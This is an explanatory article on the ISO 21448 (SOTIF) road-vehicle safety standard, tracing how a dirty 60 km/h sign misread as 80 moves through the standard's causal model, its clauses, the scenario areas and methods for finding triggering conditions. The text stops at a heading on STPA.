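# Misread Traffic Signs under the SOTIF Standard ISO 21448

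## What ISO 21448 covers and how cars read signs

ISO 21448 is an international safety standard that covers harm road vehicles cause when nothing in them is broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in June 2022. Engineers call its subject safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability.

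A misread traffic sign is a simple case. Suppose a car that sets its speed from the limits its camera recognises passes a dirty 60 km/h sign at the start of roadworks. The recognition software outputs 80, and the car drives at 80 past people working beside the lane, although the camera has no defect and the software runs as written. A gap in the specification can cause similar harm. One of ISO's examples is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it.

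### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

ISO 26262, the older standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions, meaning failures and other departures from what the designers intended, so it does not cover this case. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this approach implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. The assumption fails for a sign classifier, because its designers intend it to infer a number from a noisy picture, and some of those inferences will be wrong.

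Three standards now cover different risks in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262, whose vocabulary appears in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the systems work as built but their specification or technology is inadequate. ISO/SAE 21434, which the engineering association SAE International issued with ISO and lists as *Road Vehicles* (2021), covers the management of cybersecurity risk from concept to decommissioning.

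If a failing memory chip corrupted the image of the 60 sign, the error would fall under ISO 26262. Dirt on the sign falls under ISO 21448, since ISO lists weather and passive infrastructure among the causes the standard covers. If an intruder broke into the car's network and inserted a false speed limit, the attack would fall under ISO/SAE 21434. A sign that someone has repainted is harder to classify because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

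The distinction between a fault and an insufficiency is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, which are design flaws present in every car of that design. It separates the two because their remedies differ. A better sensor, a different specification or a restriction on where the function operates might help the car at the roadworks, but replacing the camera with an identical one would not.

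### From camera image to driving speed

A traffic sign 200 m away can occupy as few as 10 by 10 pixels in a camera image (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*). That leaves hardly a pixel for the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from an 8. Glare, darkness and bad weather make the image worse. The system described in the paper, developed at the chipmaker Qualcomm, therefore adds lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and detects the strong reflection from a sign's coating. Lidar helps to find the sign, but the system still needs the camera to read the printed number.

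The next step is detection. A neural network searches the image and draws a box around each candidate sign. The system can fail to report a sign that applies to the car (a missed sign) or report a sign that does not exist (a false detection).

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system that runs on a small computer suited to a vehicle. After detection, a second network classifies the sign. It receives the contents of the box plus a margin around it and assigns a probability to each of 41 sign types, and the system outputs the most probable type. Suppose the network gives the dirty sign a probability of 0.5 for "80" and 0.4 for "60". The system outputs 80, and the output doesn't show that 60 was nearly as likely unless the designers pass the probabilities on. A misread sign is one that the system detects but assigns to the wrong class or value.

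A moving car's camera captures the same sign many times, so the software also tracks the sign by linking its boxes from frame to frame. This is difficult because common tracking methods assume constant velocity, while the sign's image grows and shifts faster and faster as the car approaches. Lazar and colleagues run two motion models side by side, one for constant acceleration and one for acceleration that changes at a constant rate. On driving they chose for its difficulty, the full tracker found 74% of the true signs, against 71% for a tuned conventional tracker, with no loss of precision (the share of reported signs that are real).

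Tracking a sign across frames makes it possible to vote on its label. Mishra and colleagues keep the last five classifications of each tracked sign and take the most frequent label. Once a label has appeared often enough and with enough confidence, the software locks it, and only strong contrary evidence can then change it. This raised classification accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over judging each frame alone. The gain comes from correcting errors that vary between frames, such as those caused by motion blur or the flash of oncoming headlights. Dirt stays in the same place in every frame, so all five classifications may be the same wrong label, such as 80, and locking that label makes the error harder to correct.

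The system must also decide whether the sign applies to the car. Lazar and colleagues first discard signs that lie away from the drivable area on a map, signs more than 100 m ahead and signs that face the other way. At 108 km/h, the distance limit leaves about 3.3 seconds before the car reaches the sign. A further classifier then judges the content, for instance whether a speed limit for one lane applies to the car's lane. An error at this stage produces a wrongly applied sign, as when the car correctly reads a 60 limit for the exit lane but slows down on the main carriageway.

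Their system also labels each sign as readable, unreadable (which includes severe weathering) or seen from behind. For the car at the roadworks, this label could matter more than anything else in the chain, because the rest of the car can act on a report that a sign is present but unreadable.

After reading a speed limit sign, a car may show the limit on the dashboard, warn the driver, or adjust its speed. A car that drives itself in town must also stop at stop signs. Under European Union rules, an intelligent speed assistance system must display the limit and either warn the driver or control the car's speed. It can use road signs, signals from infrastructure and map data. The equipment became mandatory for new vehicle types on 6 July 2022 and for all new vehicles on 7 July 2024 (Council of the EU, 2021). The rules require only driver assistance, not self-driving capability.

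Published error rates for sign recognition vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Lazar and colleagues report that their pipeline missed 0.49% of signs across 221,068 recorded sequences from more than 60 countries. That figure counts only undetected signs, so it excludes errors such as reading a 60 speed limit sign as an 80. Mishra and colleagues tested leading recognition models and found that their scores for locating and labelling signs were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on continuous video than on still images.

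*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a sign-reading system on about 35 minutes of driving past 39 speed limit signs in construction zones. The system never reported a wrong value for a sign, but it recognised only 21 of them (53.85%), missing the rest in conditions such as night-time rain and heavy fog. Its designers had chosen to favour reliable detections over complete ones. Thirty-nine signs are too few to support a failure rate for any production car, but the results illustrate a trade-off that every designer of such a system faces, because a stricter threshold turns some misread signs into missed ones.

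### Who acts on the sign

The consequences of a misread sign depend on whether a person is watching the road. The industry describes this with six levels of driving automation, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines and ISO 21448 adopts.

| Level | Name | Who acts on a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver |
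| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver; the car may adjust its speed to the limit, and the driver must notice a wrong one |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The car steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and must correct a wrong limit |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The car; a user stands ready to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | The car, which also handles its own fallback |
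| 5 | Full driving automation | The car, on any road and in any conditions a driver could manage |

The important change comes between Levels 2 and 3, when responsibility for monitoring the surroundings passes from the driver to the system. Up to Level 2, the driver at the roadworks ought to see the 60 and brake. From Level 3 upwards, a misreading of 80 may go unchecked. The levels describe assigned roles rather than actual conduct, so in SAE International's scheme a driver who stops paying attention at Level 1 is still the driver. The level also belongs to the feature in use, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a side street. Systems that only inform or warn fall outside the scheme.

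Levels 1 to 4 work only under limited conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). ISO defines the ODD as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function, where "designed" means "specified". The conditions can concern place, time, weather or the state of the system. A manufacturer might specify motorways in dry weather and exclude roadworks.

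If roadworks are excluded from the domain to avoid the dirty 60 sign, the car still has to detect that it has reached roadworks, and signs are one of the ways to do that. Koopman and Widen argue that staying inside the domain must count as part of safety once no human operator is there to enforce it. People also use functions where they should not. In one of ISO's examples of misuse, a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, and the car fails to detect and react to a stop sign.

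### Four scenario areas and nine clauses

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas by number, and traffic signs can easily illustrate each one.

- **Area 1, known and not hazardous:** a clean 60 sign in daylight, which the developers have tested and the car reads correctly.
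- **Area 2, known and hazardous:** the dirty 60 sign, once the developers have found that dirt on the 6 makes the classifier output 80.
- **Area 3, unknown and hazardous:** a 60 sign under flickering work lamps that the car reads as 80, a combination nobody has tried.
- **Area 4, unknown and not hazardous:** a 60 sign with a bird perched on top, which nobody has considered and which the car reads correctly anyway.

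The work aims to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. A scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when developers discover it, and then to Area 1 when they successfully remedy it. No one can list the scenarios in Area 3, so evidence about them has to be indirect. Koopman and Widen note that the standard is based on the assumption that developers can make the specification complete enough before the cars go on the road, although it allows for the repeated trials they will need to do so.

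After four introductory clauses, ISO 21448 sets out the work in order from Clause 5 to Clause 13. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the sequence. In Clause 5 the manufacturer specifies and designs the function, here adopting the speed limits the car recognises. Clause 6 covers searching for hazards, such as driving at 80 in a 60 zone, both inside and outside the operational design domain, and deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable. In Clause 7 the developers look for the weaknesses behind the hazard and the conditions that activate them, such as dirt on a sign. They then judge whether the function can be safe enough as it stands.

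If the function cannot pass without changes, Clause 8 calls for measures such as a better component or a restriction on the function. The changes go back into the specification, and the process starts again at Clause 5. If the function can pass without further changes, the developers plan their testing under Clause 9. They evaluate known scenarios under Clause 10 and unknown ones under Clause 11, where the recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. Under Clause 12, they combine the results into an argument that may or may not support recommending release. Clause 13 covers monitoring after the cars reach customers.

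### Two editions and a voluntary standard

The first version was a 54-page publicly available specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019). ISO intended it for emergency intervention systems, such as automatic braking, and for Level 1 and 2 assistance systems. Developers could also consider it for higher levels, but ISO warned that additional measures might be necessary. In the cars it was mainly intended for, the driver was still expected to read the signs too.

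ISO circulated a draft of the full standard for voting between January and April 2021. ISO's 181-page *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) replaces the specification, which ISO has withdrawn. It extends the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworks the definitions to clarify how a hazard arises, and adds Clause 13 on the operation phase. Clause 13 matters for signs because road authorities introduce new ones and old ones get dirty after a car has left the factory. ISO now lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

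ISO 21448 is voluntary. ISO describes it as "a general argument framework and guidance" and cannot make a carmaker follow it. A regulator can do so by referring to the standard in national rules, and the cover of the draft version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), mentions this possibility. Although European law requires manufacturers to fit speed assistance, ISO 21448 by itself does not require anyone to show that a car won't misread a dirty 60 sign as an 80.

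## How a misread sign becomes a hazard in the standard's causal model

ISO 21448 provides a causal model for describing how the dirty 60 sign could hurt someone. A condition on the road activates a weakness in the system, which produces a wrong output that makes the vehicle behave dangerously. That behaviour harms someone if people are in the way and nobody corrects it in time. In this example, the dirt is the condition, the misread sign is the wrong output, and the speeding is the dangerous behaviour.

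### The dirty 60 sign, link by link

The causal chain starts with a triggering condition, which ISO defines as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. At the roadworks, the triggering condition is dirt that closes the gap in the 6 and makes it look like an 8. ISO also allows for several conditions that build up gradually. For example, the system might read the dirty sign correctly at noon and misread it only when a low sun washes out the remaining contrast.

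Dirt alone doesn't explain the error, since a better classifier might read the sign correctly anyway. The second link is the functional insufficiency, which here is the classifier's limited ability to tell a 6 from an 8 when part of the digit is covered. The car has this weakness from the day it leaves the factory, but it has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The car drives as intended until it meets a slower vehicle on a curve. The radar detects that vehicle late, so the car brakes too late. Under the standard, both the condition and the weakness are "potential" until someone has established that they can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

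Once the dirt activates the weakness, the classifier outputs 80. This wrong output is what people usually mean by a misread sign. ISO calls it an output insufficiency, a term it uses only for the wrong output of a component.

Hazardous behaviour, by contrast, is a property of the whole vehicle. The speed controller accepts the false limit of 80 and the car accelerates past the sign, even if every other component performs well. Conrad and Schildbach analyse a motion planner that receives speed limits from a separate module every 50 milliseconds, and they assume that these limits are always accurate. This is reasonable for studying the planner alone, but a planner built on that assumption would treat the false 80 as the legal limit.

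Speeding past an empty work site harms nobody, but it becomes a hazardous event in a situation where it can cause harm, such as when workers are beside the lane. The standard treats the vehicle's behaviour as the source of the harm, and the workers' presence and the driver's failure to regain control as contributing factors.

The extra speed can determine whether the car hits someone. Suppose a worker steps into the lane 35 m ahead, the driver takes one second to react, and the brakes then slow the car at 8 m/s². From 60 km/h, the car stops after about 34 m, just short of the worker. From 80 km/h, it travels 22 m before the brakes act and hits the worker at about 61 km/h.

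The driver could have prevented this by noticing the wrong limit earlier. Perhaps the driver was looking at a phone, or trusted the 80 on the dashboard, or couldn't read the dirty sign either. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, trace the probability of harm to how often the source of a hazard shows itself, how long the vehicle operates where harm is possible, and how likely someone is to control the event. For a single drive past the roadworks, this becomes a product:

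P(harm) = P(misread) × P(worker in the way | misread) × P(no correction | misread and worker in the way)

For illustration, if the car misreads one such sign in 1,000, a worker is in the way on one in 100 of those occasions, and the driver fails to react one time in five, harm follows on one drive in 500,000. The vertical bars mean "given that", and they matter because the factors can rise together. Spray and darkness that hide the sign from the camera also hide the sign and the worker from the driver, so multiplying separate averages could understate the risk.

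### Confusing the cause with the error

Much writing on the subject doesn't distinguish these links. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), which describes software that builds test scenes for autonomous systems, defines a whole simulated scenario as a triggering condition if running it exposes a functional gap that violates a safety constraint. By that definition, the entire drive through the roadworks would count, and the dirt would be one detail among many. Patel and colleagues describe a triggering condition and an operational situation as leading directly to unintended vehicle behaviour, which leaves out the classifier's output. Conrad and Schildbach remark that not all the triggering conditions listed in an earlier study of lane-keeping assistance seem to meet the standard's definition.

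The older vocabulary may have encouraged this. ISO (2019) used "triggering events", which the 2022 edition replaced with "triggering conditions". An event happens at a point in time, which describes the misreading better than the dirt, since dirt can sit on a sign for weeks.

A team that mistakenly records "60 read as 80" as its triggering condition will probably test the car by feeding a false 80 to the speed controller. This usefully tests how the car responds to a wrong limit, but it can't reveal what makes the camera misread the sign, and nobody on the team has a reason to photograph dirty signs.

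### Missed, false and wrongly applied signs

The same chain covers the other ways in which sign recognition can go wrong.

| Error | Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Output insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour | Hazardous event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed stop sign | A branch covers half the sign | The detector is weak on partly hidden signs | No sign reported | The car enters the junction without stopping | Another car is crossing |
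| False detection | A round red-and-white advertisement stands beside a motorway | The detector relies too heavily on shape and colour | A 30 km/h limit reported | The car brakes hard from 120 km/h | A lorry is close behind |
| Wrongly applied sign | A motorway's 100 km/h sign is visible from the service road beside it | The software can't reliably match signs to roads | A correctly read 100 assigned to the wrong road | The car accelerates to 100 km/h on the service road | A cyclist is ahead |

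A missed sign is harder to notice than a misread one because it leaves the driver and the software no wrong value to question. A false detection shows that reading a limit too low can also injure someone. When a sign is wrongly applied, the classifier has read it correctly and the weakness is in the step that decides whether the sign is relevant, so an engineer who checked only the classifier's accuracy would find nothing to fix.

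### Gaps in the specification and limits of performance

ISO 21448 uses the term "insufficiency of specification" for a gap in the specification and "performance insufficiency" for a limit of technical capability. Conrad and Schildbach apply the standard's example of a sign missing from the specification to a Level 4 motorway function that encounters an unusual motorway sign. The sign's unfamiliar design is the triggering condition, even if the sign is clean, well lit and legible to a person.

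A classifier that must choose among 41 sign types, like the one Mishra and colleagues describe, cannot correctly classify a 42nd. It may assign the sign to the most similar type, which produces a misread sign, or a confidence threshold may suppress the result, which produces a missed one. The developers have to add the sign to the specification and then train the classifier on it. A sharper camera would not help, because the system would still have no class for the sign.

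Performance insufficiencies include a sensor's limited range and too little computing power. The classifier's trouble with a dirty 6 looks like one, but it is at least partly a weakness of specification if nobody wrote down that the classifier must cope with a certain amount of dirt, and the training pictures therefore contained only clean signs. This is because ISO counts requirements that developers derive from the specification, including those on single components, as part of the specification. Finding the cause matters more than labeling it, because a team won't discover a missing requirement by enlarging its neural network.

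The specification can also be inadequate at vehicle level. For example, it might require the car to adopt any recognised limit at once, even if that means accelerating into roadworks because of a single sign. In ISO's model, a triggering condition that activates a vehicle-level insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour, without a component's wrong output in between. The car at the roadworks may have both a classifier that misreads dirty digits and a rule that relies too heavily on its output.

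In ISO's example of a performance insufficiency involving a sign, a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The error doesn't involve reading the sign. In ISO's terms, the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, which might be a sign standing straight ahead on the outside of a bend. The performance insufficiency is in the braking system, and ISO suggests "low accuracy of perception or misclassification by algorithm". Strictly speaking, this combines two links in the causal chain, because a misclassification is an output and the insufficiency is the limited accuracy behind it.

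The example also shows that a sign, as a physical object, can lead a car to cause a rear-end collision even if the car ignores the sign's content.

### One weakness or several together

If the car adopts whatever speed limit its only camera reports, the classifier's weakness is a single-point functional insufficiency, meaning that it leads directly to hazardous behaviour once something activates it. The car could instead have two cameras with separately trained classifiers and raise its speed only if both report the higher limit. Each classifier's weakness would then be a multiple-point functional insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with a weakness in another component. A map of speed limits could replace the second camera.

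The distinction affects how much testing a manufacturer has to do. A passage of the standard reproduced in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) allows lower validation targets for multiple-point insufficiencies, "subject to independence considerations". That condition is hard to meet for signs. If each classifier misread one sign in 1,000 and the errors were independent, both would misread the same sign only one time in a million. A smear on one camera's lens doesn't affect the other camera, so independence is plausible in that case. Dirt on the sign is visible to both cameras, and in the worst case both classifiers fail together, which raises the rate of joint errors to one in 1,000.

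### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO defines misuse as use in a way the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. The definition excludes deliberate alteration of the system and use intended to cause harm. ISO distinguishes two kinds of misuse by their place in the causal chain.

Direct misuse can help cause the hazardous behaviour itself. In ISO's example, a driver uses a motorway function in a city and it misses a stop sign. Its designers may not have designed it to recognise stop signs, because drivers don't meet them on motorways, so it can miss one even without dirt or glare. Switching the function on in the city is a potential triggering condition, or part of one, since the car must also reach a stop sign before anything goes wrong.

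The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, even if the user manual forbids it. ISO also classes activation outside the operational design domain as direct misuse, whether or not the car can determine its location and block the activation. Developers therefore have to consider a missing block as a possible weakness of their design.

Indirect misuse leaves the car's behaviour unchanged but makes the car harder to control or the resulting accident more severe. ISO's examples include a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 system and a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt while the car drives itself. At the roadworks, the driver's phone use doesn't cause the camera to read 80. It only keeps the driver from noticing the error, so ISO does not count it as a triggering condition.

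Many cars have a second camera that monitors the driver, and it can have weaknesses of its own. ISO works through a Level 2 example with such a camera, and the dirty sign fits it easily. Dirt makes the sign camera output 80. The driver is looking at a phone, and the monitoring camera fails to detect this because of the driver's dark sunglasses. In ISO's example, harm occurs only if the scenario contains the inattention and both triggering conditions, one for each camera. An analysis that covered only the sign would miss the sunglasses and therefore a chance to prevent the harm.

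### How long an error has to last

The standard's model treats a wrong output as either present or absent, but perception software produces a new output many times a second, and most isolated errors do no damage. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) refine the model with the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), which replaces the single wrong output with a sequence of errors over time. A hazardous error pattern specifies which sequences are bad enough to cause hazardous behaviour. A hazardous behaviour pattern specifies how large and how long a departure from the vehicle's intended behaviour must be to count as hazardous. For example, driving at 62 km/h for one second in a 60 km/h zone and driving at 80 km/h through the whole zone both depart from the intended behaviour, but only the latter is likely to matter.

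STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by whether they change what the sensors receive and whether they affect the step from hazardous behaviour to harm. Dirt on the sign changes only the camera image. A worker in the lane appears in the image and can also be hurt. A slippery road lengthens the braking distance without changing the image, so it can make the accident worse but can't be a triggering condition for the misreading. Engineers can ignore conditions that have neither effect.

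The accompanying method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), works backwards from the vehicle's behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima demonstrate it on a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. The car should brake gently, at 1 m/s², but can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. They calculate that interruptions in braking totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision, because harder braking afterwards makes up for them. Above 3.57 seconds, a collision in the most severe injury class becomes possible.

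Next they ask what input would make the planner go without braking for that long. In their model, the planner doesn't brake in any time step in which the tracking software loses the stationary vehicle. The tracker depends on the detector but keeps tracking an object through short gaps, so it can fill in missed detections and never adds any. At ten frames a second, fewer than 19 missed detections among the 150 frames of the approach therefore cannot cause a collision. The backward reasoning ends at the detector, because nobody can derive from a neural network which images it will fail on. Engineers have to test the detector to estimate how often it produces the hazardous pattern.

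Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the model by fitting it to a complete automated driving system and running that system in a detailed simulator, where they suppressed detections for a set number of consecutive frames. The model predicted that 16 missed frames would be safe. In 100 simulated runs for each setting, 23 missed frames caused no collisions, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused a collision in every run. The prediction was conservative, mainly because it was based on the car accelerating as hard as it could whenever it lost sight of the obstacle. The narrow gap between 23 and 27 frames shows why a detection rate alone is a poor measure of safety: two detectors that miss the same number of frames can differ greatly in risk if one scatters its misses and the other bunches them together.

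Czarnecki and Kuwajima also modelled a car that fails to yield at a junction with a stop sign. The same reasoning applies well there, because the car can still stop if it detects the sign late but in time. A speed limit differs because the car passes the sign and then relies on the stored value, whereas an obstacle stays in view until the car reaches it. With the five-frame vote that Mishra and colleagues use, a single frame misread as 80 has no effect, but three out of five at the end of the approach are enough to set the wrong limit, which may persist until the next sign. The hazardous pattern for a misread limit is therefore short, and dirt produces it by causing a steady error.

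The refinement leads Czarnecki and Kuwajima to argue that identifying triggering conditions, as the standard calls for, may be neither feasible nor necessary. A detector may fail because of an object's surroundings or some quality of the image that nobody can put into words. To prove that one condition caused the failure, an engineer may need a second image that differs only in that condition. They propose dividing the expected driving conditions into groups, measuring how often the hazardous error pattern occurs in each, and weighting the results by how common each group is. Known triggering conditions would still help engineers choose the groups and fix the detector's weakness.

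The objection is fairly weak for the dirty sign, since someone can wipe the sign clean and photograph it again. It is stronger for a clean sign that the car misreads for no visible reason. But the statistical alternative also has a weakness, because an average over "roadworks signs in daylight" can look excellent even if the classifier fails every time on a rare kind of dirt. Searching for triggering conditions is one way to find such cases.

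MoSAFE also needs components whose outputs people can interpret. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that its backward reasoning does not apply to driving systems that consist mainly of neural networks, whose parts exchange internal representations that people cannot read. A car with such a system may never produce the value "80". Engineers could observe that it drove too fast past the sign, but they would have no separate output insufficiency to examine.

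### Do the definitions cover enough?

Koopman and Widen object to the definition of harm, the last step in the causal chain. ISO 21448 takes its definition of risk from ISO 26262, where harm means physical injury or damage to the health of persons. Some failures to obey signs seem to be safety problems even though they injure nobody. The incidents Koopman and Widen collect include robotaxis that entered closed roads, one of which drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. They also describe a car that takes an apparently open lane meant for construction vehicles, despite "road closed" signs in the lanes beside it.

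Their most awkward case for the standard is a US safety recall of a driving automation system. Its developers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), so the behavior did not come from misreading a sign. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling stops reduce rear-end collisions and so improve safety overall. They argue that people would still see an unreasonable risk in a machine that breaks traffic law by design. That judgment is hard to explain with a model that traces every problem to a probability of injury.

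They also doubt that a manufacturer can reach an acceptable level of risk before release if many hazards remain and each is very rare. Unusual signs could well fit this pattern, with thousands of odd designs and placements that a single car seldom meets but a large fleet meets every day.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints. A limit on risk is only one of these, and obeying stop signs could be another. They replace harm with "loss", which includes damage to property, injury to animals and negative effects on society, and they define risk by the probability of a loss or pattern of losses and its importance to the people affected. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, says more bluntly that absence of unreasonable risk means "not dangerous enough to be recalled" and that acceptable safety requires more.

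Nolte and colleagues agree that purely technical definitions can be too narrow, but they think the new vocabulary is unnecessary because existing definitions of risk already allow for more than physical or monetary harm. Engineers could keep defining risk as a combination of probability and severity, and widen "harm" to include violations of what people value, such as mobility or compliance with the law. In their view, "loss" mainly moves the complexity to another word, and it describes the effects of harm instead of the harm itself.

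Both proposals would treat rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction as a safety problem, but they differ on whether other benefits can outweigh the violation. Nolte and colleagues' approach treats obeying the sign as one value to weigh among several, while Koopman and Widen's constraint holds even if breaking it would reduce injuries. For traffic signs, the constraint seems closer to how the law treats human drivers, who may not ignore a stop sign just because they think the junction is clear.

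The dispute has not yet changed the standard's definition of SOTIF. ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026, and its listed scope keeps the 2022 edition's definition.

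## Finding the conditions under which signs are misread

In Clause 7 of ISO 21448, developers apply the causal chain to their own car. Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues summarise the clause's objective in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*: developers must identify the potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions that contribute to hazardous behaviour, and evaluate their effect on safety. The clause has separate subclauses for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for foreseeable misuse. In the roadworks case, the subclause on planning algorithms covers the rule that the car adopts any recognised limit, and the one on sensors and actuators covers the camera.

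An analyst can search for these conditions deductively or inductively. A deductive search starts with hazardous behaviour, such as driving at 80 in a 60 zone, and works back to its causes. An inductive search starts with a condition, such as dirt on a sign, and works forward to its effects on the vehicle. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* that an inductive search starts from known conditions, so it does little to find new ones.

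### Lists of conditions

Most teams probably begin with a list of things that vary on the road, which engineers call scenario factors. An annex to ISO's 2021 draft gives an example of how to build one. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, built a database from the standard's annex and a British Standards Institution taxonomy. The database divides broad categories into finer ones. Environmental conditions include weather, weather includes rain, snow and fog, and each of those can be light, medium or heavy.

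They tried it on a robot vehicle that brakes for obstacles it detects with four lidars. The base case was a dry, one-way road in clear weather with a stationary object at the end. They then added one condition at a time and discussed with developers how it could affect the sensors, the perception software, the decision to brake or the brakes themselves. Heavy fog (defined as visibility below 200 m) could make the lidars report objects that aren't there, so the robot would brake unnecessarily. Rain above 7.6 mm an hour wets the road, and the robot might hit an object even though it had detected it correctly.

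The same procedure works for signs. The base case is a clean 60 sign in daylight, and the analyst adds dirt, then low sun, then a hedge. The thresholds again need to be specific enough for an engineer to reproduce, such as "dirt covers the gap in the 6" rather than just "dirty". The table applies the procedure to a car that sets its speed from signs.

| Source | Triggering condition | Likely error | Effect on speed |
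|---|---|---|---|
| The sign | Faded print | Missed | Old limit stays |
| | Dirt closes the gap in the 6 | Misread as 80 | Too fast |
| | Bent or twisted post | Missed, or wrongly applied to a side road | Either way |
| | LED display flickers out of step with the camera's exposure | Missed or misread | Either way |
| | National variant, such as a 60 km/h sign just past a border with a country that uses miles | Misread as 60 mph (97 km/h) | Too fast |
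| Its surroundings | Foliage or a parked lorry hides the sign | Missed | Old limit stays |
| | A lorry carries an "80" sticker showing its own top speed | False detection | Too fast in a 60 zone, too slow on a motorway |
| | A parallel road or exit lane has its own sign | Wrongly applied | Either way |
| | A branch hides the small plate reading "when wet" | Wrongly applied on a dry road | Too slow |
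| Light and weather | Low sun behind the sign | Missed | Old limit stays |
| | Headlights reflect off the sign and wash out the digits | Missed or misread | Either way |
| | Fog, spray or heavy rain | Missed or read late | Old limit stays, perhaps briefly |
| | Snow sticks to the sign | Missed or misread | Either way |
| The car | Dirt or ice on the windscreen in front of the camera | Missed, sign after sign | Old limit stays |
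| | Camera sits at a slightly wrong angle or vibrates | Missed or wrongly applied | Either way |
| | Windscreen glass distorts the image | Misread at a distance | Either way |

ISO mentions vibration at a sensor's mounting and the optical properties of the windscreen. Graffiti also belongs in a table of such conditions, although it is a borderline case because the standard excludes deliberate acts.

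### Which errors make the car too fast

The car goes too fast when it accepts a limit higher than the true one. Comparing the two limits shows whether a misread sign has this effect, but the effect of a missed sign depends on the previous limit. If the car comes from a 100 km/h road and misses the 60 sign, it passes the workers at 100, which is worse than misreading the sign as 80. If it misses the sign that ends the roadworks, it stays at 60 on an open road, which annoys the driver and everyone behind. The hedge and the classifier may be the same in both cases.

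Reading a speed limit as lower than it is mostly just annoys the driver, provided that the car slows gently. But braking hard for a false 30 on a motorway is dangerous, so an analyst can't dismiss every error that lowers the speed. Annoyance can also affect safety, since a driver who has learned to override the car's wrong limits may also override a correct one. In a car that only displays the limit, an error affects the speed only if the driver believes the displayed limit.

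Each condition in the list therefore needs a second entry for the situation in which it occurs. Somebody can assess the danger of "foliage hides the first sign of a lower speed limit", whereas "foliage hides sign" is too coarse to assess.

### Cause trees

In a cause tree, the analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and branches down to its causes. Suppose the event is "the car adopts a limit above 60 at the roadworks". Below it, an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone: the classifier reads the 60 as 80, the camera misses the sign and the old limit stays, the detector detects a sticker on a lorry as a sign, or the software applies a sign from the road alongside. The misreading branch ends in an AND gate because it requires both dirt that closes the gap in the 6 and a classifier that misreads the altered digit.

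The tree can also give a probability. If the car checks the camera against a map, another AND gate combines a camera error with a map error. Suppose the camera misreads one sign in 1,000 and the map is wrong for one sign in 50. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint error in 50,000 signs. But speed limits at roadworks are temporary, and the map may well still show the old limit. If the map is wrong at nearly all roadworks, the joint error rate there is close to one in 1,000, fifty times the rate calculated from the tree.

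Adee's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, supervised partly at the car supplier Bosch, traces this kind of problem to three assumptions that cause trees inherit from the older fault trees: basic events are independent, each event either happens or doesn't, and a cause always produces its effect. Traffic signs fit none of these assumptions well. A sign can be more or less dirty, and a camera may read the same dirty sign correctly from one lane and wrongly from the next. Analysts can add conditional probabilities and correction factors for dependence, but they first have to notice that the map and the roadworks are connected.

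ISO 21448 also refers to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst goes through the parts of a system and considers what would happen if each one failed. Adee's main objection is that FMEA covers only single failures. An analyst using it would probably identify the case of a camera blinded by low sun, but could miss a hidden sign combined with an outdated map.

### STPA for the command "set speed to recognised limit"

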